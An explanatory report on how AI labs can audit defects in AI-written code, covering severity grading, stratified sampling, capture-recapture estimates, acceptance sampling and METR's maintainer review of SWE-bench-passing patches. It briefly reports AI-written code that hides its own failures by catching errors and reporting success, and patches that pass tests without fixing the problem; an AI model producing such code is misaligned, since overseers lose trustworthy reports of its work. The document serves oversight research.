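Assessors can also find it hard to agree on fine-grained types. Tufano and colleagues' assessors chose identical sets of labels for 40% of commits before discussing their disagreements, and agreed on at least one of the eight main branches for 65%. They were still developing the list as they worked, so a team with a finished list should do better. But auditors with small samples would be safer reporting trends by branch than by each of the 87 types.

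### What disagreement does to a trend

Suppose the first grader in the table above handles the spring audit and the second handles the summer audit. Each audit finds 100 defects, and the two sets are equally bad. The company will report 20 severe defects in spring and 30 in summer, an increase of 50%, only because it changed graders. Two graders with a kappa of 0.47 can produce a false trend of that size.

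A company can avoid this problem by keeping the same grader, but that grader's mistakes can still hide part of a real change. Suppose ten of 100 defects are truly severe. The grader recognises eight of them and wrongly calls nine of the 90 milder defects severe, for a total of 17. Next quarter, 20 of 100 defects are truly severe. With the same error rates, the grader recognises 16 and wrongly adds eight, for a total of 24. The reported number rises by 41%, although the real number has doubled. Severe defects are usually rare, so even a small error rate among the many mild ones can produce more false severe grades than correct ones.

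Kappa alone doesn't show which problem a company has. If two graders each call 20 defects severe but often disagree about which ones, the total will be steady but kappa will be poor. A company reporting a trend should also publish how many defects each grader called severe.

### Making grades more repeatable

Written criteria about harm leave less to a grader's personal judgment than words such as "major". AIODC uses three criteria: how critical the application is, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the failure spreads through the system. Calboreanu's scale gives the highest grade to defects that risk a silent failure while the system runs. An AI company could combine these ideas and call a defect severe if it could change a research decision, or get into a trained model, without causing a visible error. A defect that would ruin an expensive run but cause an obvious crash might be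 moderate, and one that wastes a few minutes of a reader's time would be minor.

The criteria also have to specify whether graders judge possible or actual harm. IEEE's definition of severity allows both. If graders use actual harm, a leak that a reviewer catches before training is minor and the same leak found a month later is severe. Better review would then make the same defects look milder, which would mix up severity with discovery stage. For a retrospective, it makes more sense to grade the harm a defect could plausibly do if nobody caught it, and to record any actual harm separately.

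Chillarege and colleagues recommended a small number of clearly distinct classes, since people make fewer mistakes when they have fewer options. A scale of three or four grades is probably enough for an audit that finds a few dozen defects, because extra grades would leave only a handful of defects in each.

Two people should grade each defect without seeing each other's answers. IEEE requires organisations to decide in advance how they will resolve disagreements. Alannsary trained his annotators for two hours with sample cases and had a third expert settle disputes, while Tufano and colleagues brought in two more researchers to settle theirs. The company should calculate kappa from the original grades, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of whether another pair would reach the same result.

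Graders should see neither each other's answers nor the stage at which a defect was discovered, because they may grade a defect more harshly if they know it reached production. The description can also leave out the date. If graders receive spring and summer defects in one shuffled pile, any change in their standards will affect both quarters about equally. Regrading the spring defects takes extra time, but regrading a random portion would be enough to show whether standards had changed.

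Calboreanu also suggests objective proxies for severity, which are measurable facts about a defect. He counts the pairs of files with mismatched field names, and for a wrong time limit or formula he measures the size of the error relative to the documented value. Similar measures for research code include the number of later experiments that used a faulty result and the computing time needed to repeat them. In the invented example, correcting the script changes the score by 15 points, which any grader can check. But a proxy covers only part of the harm. A 15-point error in a chart that nobody used may matter less than a one-point error that decided which model to release.

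A program can also assign grades by fixed rules, which makes the grades repeatable. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for code that hides its own failures, for example by catching an error and reporting success. It found 0.435 high-severity patterns per file in code attributed to AI and 0.242 in human-written code. Parris was evaluating his own tool, and he acknowledges that some of the flagged patterns are intentional. The scanner gives a pattern the same grade whether it appears in a throwaway script or in the code that determines if a model is safe to release. Such a tool could point graders to suspicious code, but people would still have to judge the consequences.

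### Defects missing from each source

Like bug reports, the commits that Tufano and colleagues collected cover only defects that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often AI-written code is defective. They also exclude every fix whose commit message doesn't attribute the defect to an AI tool, and all private code, including nearly all code inside AI companies.

The conversations include mistakes that developers corrected before committing anything, but the search kept only conversations in which ChatGPT apologised. To test this choice, the researchers read 30 conversations without an apology and found relevant issues in two. They also read 30 that were too long for the main study and found 128 issues in 21 of them. All of these fitted existing types, which suggests that the list of types is fairly complete for this kind of work. These checks don't help with mistakes that neither the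 developer nor the model noticed.

Interviews can reveal problems that people rarely write down. Five of the 11 types found only through interviews concern testing, such as tests that cover too little of the code. However, the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and people remember striking or irritating failures better than dull ones. Nineteen of the 20 participants said AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading, so the participants had reason to think they had missed some.

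CR-Bench's defects all had a bug report and a known fix. Pereira and colleagues then removed cases that Claude classified as not preventable by more careful review and cases that they couldn't trace to a single pull request. These and similar steps cut the full collection from 2,294 cases to 584. The filters make sense for testing reviewers, but they remove some of the defects that would reveal the most about the limits of review.

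According to IEEE's standard, a defect can't be classified until someone detects it. Since a random audit also covers outputs that nobody has complained about, auditors may find defects that fit none of the existing types. They should label these "other" and describe them in writing instead of forcing them into the nearest type. If "other" keeps growing, the company needs to revise its list and reclassify a sample of older defects, so that mistakes don't look new just because their type was recently added.

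## A worked audit of one quarter's pull requests

Once auditors agree on how to grade defects, they can estimate how many serious ones got past ordinary review in a whole quarter. In a hypothetical example, a lab's AI agents open 20,000 pull requests in one quarter. Of these, 2,000 change code that trains or evaluates models, where an unnoticed error can mislead researchers for months. The other 18,000 change less sensitive code, such as internal dashboards and job-scheduling tools.

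### Drawing the sample

The auditors use a random number generator to pick 300 requests from the high-risk group and 300 from the rest. This is a stratified sample, a random sample drawn separately from groups of differing risk. A single draw of 600 from the full list would include only about 60 high-risk requests, and the auditors would probably find just two or three serious defects among them. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a standard for factory inspection, describes stratified samples in which each group's share of the sample matches its share of the whole. The lab samples the high-risk group more heavily because it most needs an answer about that code.

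The auditors have to read every pull request in the random sample. If they swap a 4,000-line change for a shorter one, they leave out the kind of change that ordinary reviewers also struggle to read.

The audit samples from all the pull requests that agents opened, including those never merged into the shared codebase. Reviewers reject some requests because they find serious defects in them, and an audit of merged requests alone would not count the defects caught this way. In the high-risk sample, ordinary review caught 28 serious defects. If ten of those were in requests that reviewers rejected outright, an audit of merged requests would count only 18.

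Two auditors separately read each high-risk request, and one auditor reads each of the others, for a total of 900 readings. At an hour per reading, this work would occupy about two people full-time for a quarter.

### From the sample to the whole quarter

The auditors find a serious escaped defect in 12 of the high-risk requests and in 3 of the others, all in merged code. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no request has more than one serious defect.

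| Group | Requests opened | Sampled | Requests that each sampled one represents | Sampled requests with a serious escaped defect | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,000 | 300 | 6.67 | 12 (4%) | 80 |
| Rest | 18,000 | 300 | 60 | 3 (1%) | 180 |

The estimate for the quarter is 80 + 180 = 260 requests, or 1.3% of the 20,000. The unweighted figure, 15 out of 600, is 2.5%, which is almost twice as high because high-risk requests make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the total. Sampling 450 high-risk requests and 150 others would raise the unweighted figure to about 3.3%, even with the same defect rates.

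The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the auditors repeated the draw. It depends on each group's share of the total (0.1 and 0.9), its defect rate and its sample size:

√(0.1² × 0.04 × 0.96/300 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99/300) ≈ 0.005

The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 50 to 470 requests. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lower-risk group, where one more finding would add 60 requests to the estimate. A single random sample of 600 requests would have had a slightly smaller standard error of about 0.46 points, so the lab gives up a little precision on the total to learn much more about its high-risk code.

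Even so, an audit of this size is not precise enough to track trends reliably. If both defect rates doubled in the next quarter, the overall estimate would rise by about 1.3 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points, so the lab could easily mistake a real doubling for chance. In the high-risk group alone, a rise from 4% to 8% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

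### Defects too rare for a random sample

If a share p of pull requests has a given type of defect, and auditors always recognise it, the chance of finding at least one example in n random draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, auditors need 299 draws when p is 1% and 2,995 when p is 0.1%.

Bodkin and colleagues apply this formula to their proposed audits, which test whether staff understand the work they are responsible for. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. A small number of audits can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but the number needed grows quickly as the problem gets rarer.

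The same formula gives an upper limit on the defect rate when an audit finds no defects. The auditors set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p, the highest defect rate at which they would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

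If the auditors had found no defects in the 300 lower-risk requests, they could say with 95% confidence that the defect rate was below 1%. That would still allow up to 180 defective requests among the 18,000. If the auditors noticed only three out of four defects, the limit would rise to about 1.3%.

Suppose two of the quarter's requests have a catastrophic defect, such as code that could delete every saved copy of a model. The auditors have a 72% chance of drawing neither if both are in the high-risk group, and a 97% chance if both are in the rest. Doubling the sample would help little. It makes more sense to list the code that could cause a catastrophe, such as code that deletes saved models, grants permissions to agents or switches off monitoring, and read every change to it. In military procurement, too, a specification could require inspectors to check every item for critical defects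 while letting them sample for lesser ones.

The lab should report defects from this targeted search separately. Adding them to the 15 from the random sample would inflate the estimate, because the auditors chose these pull requests for being dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose some work by signs of risk, especially when failures are rare, and some at random so that trends are meaningful.

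AI errors may also cluster. Prove AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI, gives the example of a system that misreads the tax field on every invoice from one supplier. Clustering doesn't bias the estimated share of defective requests as long as the auditors draw individual requests at random. Prove AI is therefore only partly right to argue that a clean sample is weaker evidence when errors share a cause, on the grounds that sampling arithmetic assumes independent errors. But even when the average is low, there could be a small group of requests in which nearly everything is wrong. If all three lower-risk defects came from the same faulty template, the lab should search for every other request that used it, which would be far more productive than drawing another 300 at random.

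### What the auditors miss

With only one auditor, the lab can't tell how many defects the audit missed. Four findings in 100 requests could mean that there were four defects and the auditor found them all, or that there were eight and the auditor found half. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that no amount of data from one inspector with an unknown detection rate can distinguish these possibilities. Adding a second, independent inspector makes it possible to tell them apart.

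The usual method is capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If most of the second catch is already marked, the population is probably small. In an audit, a defect that both auditors find is like a marked animal caught again.

In the high-risk sample, one auditor finds ten serious escaped defects and the other finds nine. Seven are the same, which is why the total is 12. The first auditor found seven of the second auditor's nine, so the first auditor's sensitivity is about 78%. If ten defects are 78% of the total, there are about 13:

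10 × 9 / 7 ≈ 12.9

A common correction for small numbers, (10 + 1)(9 + 1)/(7 + 1) − 1, gives almost the same answer, 12.75. By this estimate, the two auditors together missed about one defect.

Ordinary review caught 28 serious defects in the same sample and about 13 escaped, so its sensitivity was about 28/41, or 68%. Leaving out the ten caught in rejected requests would make it look like 58%. With so few defects, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 53% to 80%, even if 13 is exactly right. The same people should grade the 28 and the 12.

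Only one auditor read each lower-risk request, and the overlap suggests that one auditor finds about 74% of serious defects. If that rate holds for lower-risk requests, the three serious defects found there imply that about four were present, and the estimate for the quarter rises from 260 requests to about 330, or 1.6%.

All of these corrections are probably too small. The formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find and that the auditors' successes are independent, but some defects are obvious and others are hard for almost anyone to find. Suppose each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy defects and a 20% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each auditor will find 11 defects, and 8.5 of those will be found by both. The formula gives about 14 defects when there are 20. The estimate is too low because the auditors mostly find the same easy defects,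 and this overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

Defects that neither auditor can recognise don't affect the calculation. If the sample had ten more defects like the leaked maths problems, both auditors might miss every one. The formula would then still give 13, but ordinary review would have caught only 28 of 51 defects, or 55%. Shared blind spots are likely when both auditors use the same AI model to help them read the code, especially if that model also wrote or reviewed it.

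Estimates based on human inspectors' findings were also generally too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects, using requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects and combining the findings of real inspectors into teams of two to six. No method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the jackknife, a method that allows for easy and hard defects, still had a median error of −27%. Briand and colleagues recommended it for larger teams.

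El Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two inspectors. They found that a method that lets the inspectors differ in ability, as the formula above does, leads to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than never reinspecting. Both results can hold, because an inaccurate estimate of the number of defects can still show that more checking is worthwhile. Our lab could have four auditors read all 300 high-risk requests, but that would take 600 more readings. If they read only 75 requests to save time, they could expect about three serious defects, which is too few for any of these methods.

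Raising the estimate by a fixed percentage takes less work. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that a correction based partly on past experience improves the estimate. Briand and colleagues tried to calibrate their estimates using errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. Relying on past inspections would be particularly risky for AI-written code, since a new model may make mistakes that are harder or easier to see than the last one's.

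The lab can make its two auditors less likely to miss the same defects by choosing people who work differently. One might read the code while the other reruns the experiment and checks the data. The lab can also test the auditors by planting defects and seeing whether they find them.

Auditors also have to decide when two findings are the same defect. If they treated one of the seven shared findings as two different defects, the overlap would fall to six and the estimate would rise to 15. Gadrich and Katriel showed that auditors can avoid matching findings by measuring whether the two inspectors' counts rise and fall together from one item to the next. This method could suit long data analyses with many small errors, where matching would be tedious, but it needs more items to be equally precise.

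### How long defects take to surface

The audit estimates how many serious defects escaped, but the lab also wants to know how soon people discover such defects without an audit. The average time to discovery can be misleading because it leaves out defects that nobody has found. Suppose ten defects escape and engineers find only five, each after ten days. The average is ten days. If better monitoring had also revealed the other five, each after 80 days, the average would have been 45 days, even though the lab would have been better at finding defects.

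A better measure is the share of all requests with a known defect after a given time. The lab should calculate it from the 1,700 high-risk requests outside the audit sample, because the auditors' own discoveries would distort the timing. Suppose 800 of these requests are 90 days old and 900 are 30 days old. Engineers found serious escaped defects in eight of the older requests within the first 30 days and in another eight after that. They have also found them in nine of the newer requests. Dividing the total of 25 by 1,700 gives 1.5%, a figure that mixes requests of different ages.

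Within 90 days, 16 of the 800 older requests (2%) had a known defect. Within 30 days, 17 of all 1,700 requests (1%) had one. These fixed windows are easy to explain, but the 90-day figure excludes the 900 newer requests.

A survival curve uses every request for as long as the lab has observed it. Here a request "survives" until someone finds a serious defect in it. In the first 30 days, serious defects are found in 17 of 1,700 requests, so 99% survive. The newer requests then drop out, which leaves 792 older ones. Serious defects are found in eight of those by day 90, so about 99% survive the second period. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.99 gives about 98%, so about 2% have a known serious defect after 90 days. The fixed window gave the same answer here, but with real data the curve is usually steadier because it uses more requests for the early period.

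Based on the audit, an estimated 4.3% of high-risk pull requests have a serious escaped defect, after allowing for defects the auditors missed. If ordinary use reveals such a defect in only 2% of high-risk requests within 90 days, more than half of these defects are still undiscovered by then.

The curve applies to the newer requests only if they follow the same pattern as the older ones. If the lab switched to a new coding model halfway through the quarter, it should draw a separate curve for each model.

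*Will It Survive?* (2026) used survival curves to test the worry that developers merge AI-written code quickly and soon have to replace it. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, comparing code attributed to AI agents with human code in the same projects. When each pull request counted equally, the agents' code lasted longer on average, with developers modifying its lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93).

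The result depended on the agent, the merge date and the method of comparison. Code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, lasted about as long as human code over the whole period, but longer among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, is about how such measurement choices determine the result.

Whether code was later modified is also a poor indicator of whether anyone found a defect in it. Developers change good code to add features, and they may leave defective code alone because nobody has looked at it. The line that caused the leaked maths problems could stay in the codebase unedited for years.

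### Human-written code and blinded auditors

The audit can't show whether AI is responsible for the 4% rate of serious escaped defects in high-risk code. Training code is difficult, and people might make as many serious mistakes in it. To find out, the lab needs to compare this rate with the rate in human-written pull requests that went through the same review.

At a lab where AI writes nearly all the code, a fair comparison group of human-written pull requests may be hard to find. The requests that people still write themselves may be the hardest ones, or one-line fixes that weren't worth explaining to an agent. Auditors can match requests by project, size and risk, but not by why someone chose not to use an agent. Older human code is plentiful but went through different reviewers and tests. Randomly assigning some new tasks to people would be the cleanest solution, but it would take a lot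 of their time, and researchers who are out of practice might do worse than they once would have.

The comparison also needs many pull requests. If the true rates are 4% for AI and 2% for people, an audit of 300 requests from each group could easily miss the gap, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. The lab would need about 1,140 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and may have to combine several quarters to get that many written by people.

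The auditors should not know who wrote a pull request. Someone who distrusts AI might search its code harder and find more defects for that reason alone, while someone who has seen agents succeed for months might skim. The lab should also hide the outcome of the first review, including reviewers' comments and whether the request was merged. An auditor who sees that three colleagues approved a change may assume it is fine, and one who sees a long argument in the comments will know where to look for defects.

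Hiding this information is difficult because the auditors need some of the records that contain it. An agent's conversation with a researcher may show that the request left out something important, but it also shows that an agent wrote the code. The lab can solve this by having the auditor review each pull request twice. The auditor first gets the code, the data and a neutral description of the task, and records any defects. The auditor then opens the conversation and the review history, and records any new defects on a separate list. The lab uses only the first list to compare AI and human code, but uses both lists to estimate escaped defects.

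Auditors may still recognise an agent's style, so the lab can ask them to guess who wrote each pull request after the first reading. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed, and readers should treat small differences between AI and human code with caution.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers use random samples to decide whether to accept a whole batch of goods, called a lot. The US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War, according to the NIST handbook page *What is Acceptance Sampling?*. Testing a bullet destroyed it, so the military couldn't test them all, but with no testing, faulty bullets might have reached the battlefield. The method also works for paperwork, and the Department of Defense's standard includes "data or records" in its scope.

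A basic plan sets a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Inspectors check n random items and reject the lot if more than c are defective. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan for lots of 1,000 items in which inspectors check 134 and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. A lot with 1% defective items has about a 97% chance of passing, and one with 5% has about an 8% chance.

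The buyer chooses the plan based on an acceptable quality level, the worst average defect rate still considered satisfactory over a series of lots. The Department of Defense allows different levels for different classes of defect. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a tianpan.co blog post that applies the method to AI agents, suggests 4% for cosmetic problems in generated documentation and 0.1% for incorrect refund decisions.

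If our lab treated 1,000 high-risk requests as a lot and used the textbook plan, a lot with the lab's estimated 4% defect rate would fail about four times in five. In a common version of the method, inspectors then check every remaining item in a failed lot and replace the defective ones. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives formulas for the result. The average defect rate after inspection would fall from 4% to about 0.7%, but the lab would read an average of 833 of every 1,000 requests. At a defect rate of 1%, it would read only about 163. The method therefore saves much work only when most lots are good. These figures also assume that inspectors never miss a defect, which is much less realistic for code than for bullets.

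The Department of Defense's standard also has rules for repeated failures. If two lots fail within a run of up to five, inspectors switch to a stricter plan. They return to the normal plan after five lots in a row pass. If five lots in total fail under the stricter plan, acceptance stops until the supplier has corrected the cause. A lab could use similar rules to require more human review of an agent's work, and eventually to stop merging it. That would give the lab a threshold for action, which Bodkin and colleagues found missing from oversight retrospectives.

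According to the standard, each lot should consist of similar items made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. For AI-written code, a lot might be one week's training-code changes from one model with one set of instructions. A model update should start a new lot, because a good record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is mainly for deciding whether a lot is acceptable, not for estimating its quality. A lab that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would learn little about whether its defect rate was rising, so it should also keep the counts. A factory can reject a lot before using it, but by the time a quarterly audit finds a serious defect, researchers may already have trained a model with the code. The lab then has to correct the code, find the experiments that relied on it and decide which ones to repeat. Weekly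 lots would reduce this delay, but each would need its own sample.

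## METR's experiment: maintainers review AI code that passed its tests

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, review AI-written patches (sets of code changes) that had passed their automated tests. After adjusting for how strictly the same maintainers judged human code, METR concluded that they would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written patches.

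### A first attempt with 15 patches

METR had tried a smaller version in August 2025, using tasks from its earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20%. That result had surprised METR, partly because models were already scoring well on coding benchmarks. The slowdown may no longer hold. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a second trial gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI.

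METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one randomly chosen attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
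|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Otherwise hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed its tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Only one of the four patches had a functional fault, so most of that time would go on tests, documentation and tidying. But four patches are too few for the percentages to mean much. METR's staff also weren't maintainers of these projects, and they didn't review any human-written patches for comparison. The March study improved on all three points.

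### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. An automated grader then runs tests that should pass once the problem is fixed, along with tests that passed before and should still pass, as the research group Epoch AI explains.

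METR used the 95 problems from three of the projects. By Willison's count, 44 are from Sphinx (a documentation generator), 32 from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and 19 from pytest (a testing tool). METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality.

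The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier tests of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave their main reason. They knew people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

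The review was unrealistic in two ways. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This second instruction favored the models, because all four passing patches in the earlier study had too few tests.

The maintainers judged 265 AI patches that had passed the grader and 31 that had failed it. METR counted every failed patch as a rejection, so it needed the 31 to check whether the tests often failed good code. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from merged pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR checked 27 problems and found a valid patch that the grader had wrongly failed for only one of them. It hadn't chosen these patches at random, but correcting for the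 grader's error rate barely changed the results.

For the baseline, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged.

### How many they accepted

The five models made about 475 attempts in total, and 56% passed the tests. The maintainers would merge about 21% of all attempts, which is 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate on average, or about 38% of the patches that passed. They rejected between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). They accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%).

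METR also expressed each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model would succeed half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
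| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual horizons are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the large difference between the last two columns robust.

To adjust for noise in the reviews, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged them, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The grader passed every human patch, so the test scores needed no adjustment. The adjustment narrows the average gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. Among patches that passed the tests, it raises the acceptance rate from about 38% to about 55%, which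 is where "roughly half" comes from.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from 47 patches, so the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted acceptance rate for AI patches would then be between just under half and about 70%. Even at the top of that range, about 30% of the patches that passed the tests would be unacceptable.

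### What the human patches add

Maintainers rejected 62% of the AI code that passed its tests, but they also rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged and used. Without the human patches for comparison, readers would probably have blamed the AI for all of the rejections. Nearly a third of the apparent gap between passing tests and passing review disappears once METR takes the human patches into account.

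Personal taste can't easily explain why the AI patches did so much worse than the human baseline, unless the maintainers recognised the AI's style and disliked it. METR concedes that the maintainers may have guessed who wrote some patches. Taste may still explain many of the rejected human patches. Simon Ritter of Azul, which makes a Java platform, told LeadDev that what counts as good or bad style comes down to the maintainer's opinion, and he is probably right. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they were mostly asking for finishing touches.

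METR warns against comparing the human and AI patches directly. The AI patches were first drafts, whereas the human patches had typically been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, and the benchmark contains no human patches that the projects rejected. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people write better first drafts than these models. A fair comparison would use human pull requests as they stood before anyone had commented on them.

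### Which rejections were serious

METR sorted the rejections by main reason and ranked the reasons roughly by severity. Ranking them by what would have happened if the project had merged the patch anyway gives a different order.

| Main reason for rejection | Likely result of merging the patch |
|---|---|
| Breaks other code | Something that used to work stops working, possibly for users who never had the original problem |
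| Core function fails | The original problem remains although the project has marked it as solved, and there may be new bugs |
| Code quality | Usually no immediate harm, but later changes take longer and are riskier |
| Other | Unknown, because the maintainer recorded no specific reason |

METR ranks a failure of core function as more severe than breaking other code. For users, breaking other code can be worse, because a fix that does nothing leaves them no worse off.

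Maintainers rarely rejected patches for breakage, as Ritter noted, and more often rejected them for functional failures. *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports that functional failures made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The patches with these failures had passed the tests without solving the problem, and they would have become escaped defects at a company that relied on the tests. The remaining rejections were largely about code quality, including verbose code and departures from the project's standards.

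The mix of outcomes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and still failed at their core function. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, an improvement that acceptance rates alone don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

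The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and these ratings show that small complaints explain only part of the gap. If every patch that passed the tests and was rated above 80% counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of it came from patches that were nearly finished. By this more lenient standard, about 57% of the AI patches that passed the tests succeeded, compared with about 85% of the human ones.

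Other researchers have used specific inputs to confirm that patches can pass this benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 60 patches for Django, a web framework, that had passed the benchmark's tests but failed a stricter set. On closer reading, 52 were wrong. The other eight failed because of faults in the stricter tests, mostly because those tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. The researchers also found three wrong patches among 30 that had passed both sets. They selected patches by test result, so these numbers don't measure how common such errors are.

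A quality defect can also turn into a functional one. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that calls for a single new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the screen's error output. The result looks right today, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will reach it. The maintainer who set the task would reject the code for this, although an auditor grading by harm might call the defect minor. A retrospective therefore can't use "would a maintainer merge it?" as its severity scale.

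### Objections and METR's replies

The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR acknowledges this limitation and does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The result is still useful for judging oversight because it shows how much a reviewer has to catch when the code is first submitted.

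METR's experiment provides little evidence about how many defects human reviewers miss. The maintainers found all of the reported defects during review, and nobody re-examined the patches they accepted, some of which probably had defects too.

The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't separate the project's standards from the maintainer's. In its earlier study, METR pointed out that large, mature projects need unusually high standards of documentation and formatting, and that agents may do better elsewhere. Much research code doesn't need such high standards. Poor documentation in a throwaway analysis script may do no harm, but a functional error can still produce a false result. METR adds that open-source standards may shift as agents write and review more of the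 code.

### The trend and newer models

Between the oldest and newest of the five models, test scores rose faster than acceptance by maintainers. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year after adjustment, with a standard error of 5.5, and METR calls this only weak evidence. Among models that were the best available when they came out, which excludes GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

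Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bolder conclusion from the same data, that models had not become better programmers for over a year. Its author left out each model in turn, predicted its acceptance rate from the other four, and found that a flat line predicted better than a rising one (a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129). Five data points are too few to support that conclusion, because one unusual model, such as GPT-5, can tilt the rising line enough to make a flat one predict better even if the underlying trend is upward.

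The newest model in the study came out in September 2025. According to The Decoder, co-author Joel Becker said that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap can close quickly. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, included no repeat with newer models. A repeat would also need different tasks. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced that the company had dropped the benchmark because some of its tests were flawed and its problems had leaked into models' training data.

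The nearest thing to a follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu and colleagues cite METR's findings as evidence that older benchmarks fall short. Maintainers write the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, and divide the criteria into "blockers", which a patch must meet to be merged, and less important quality criteria. Automated tests and language models then apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads the individual patches. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score based on the criteria it meets.

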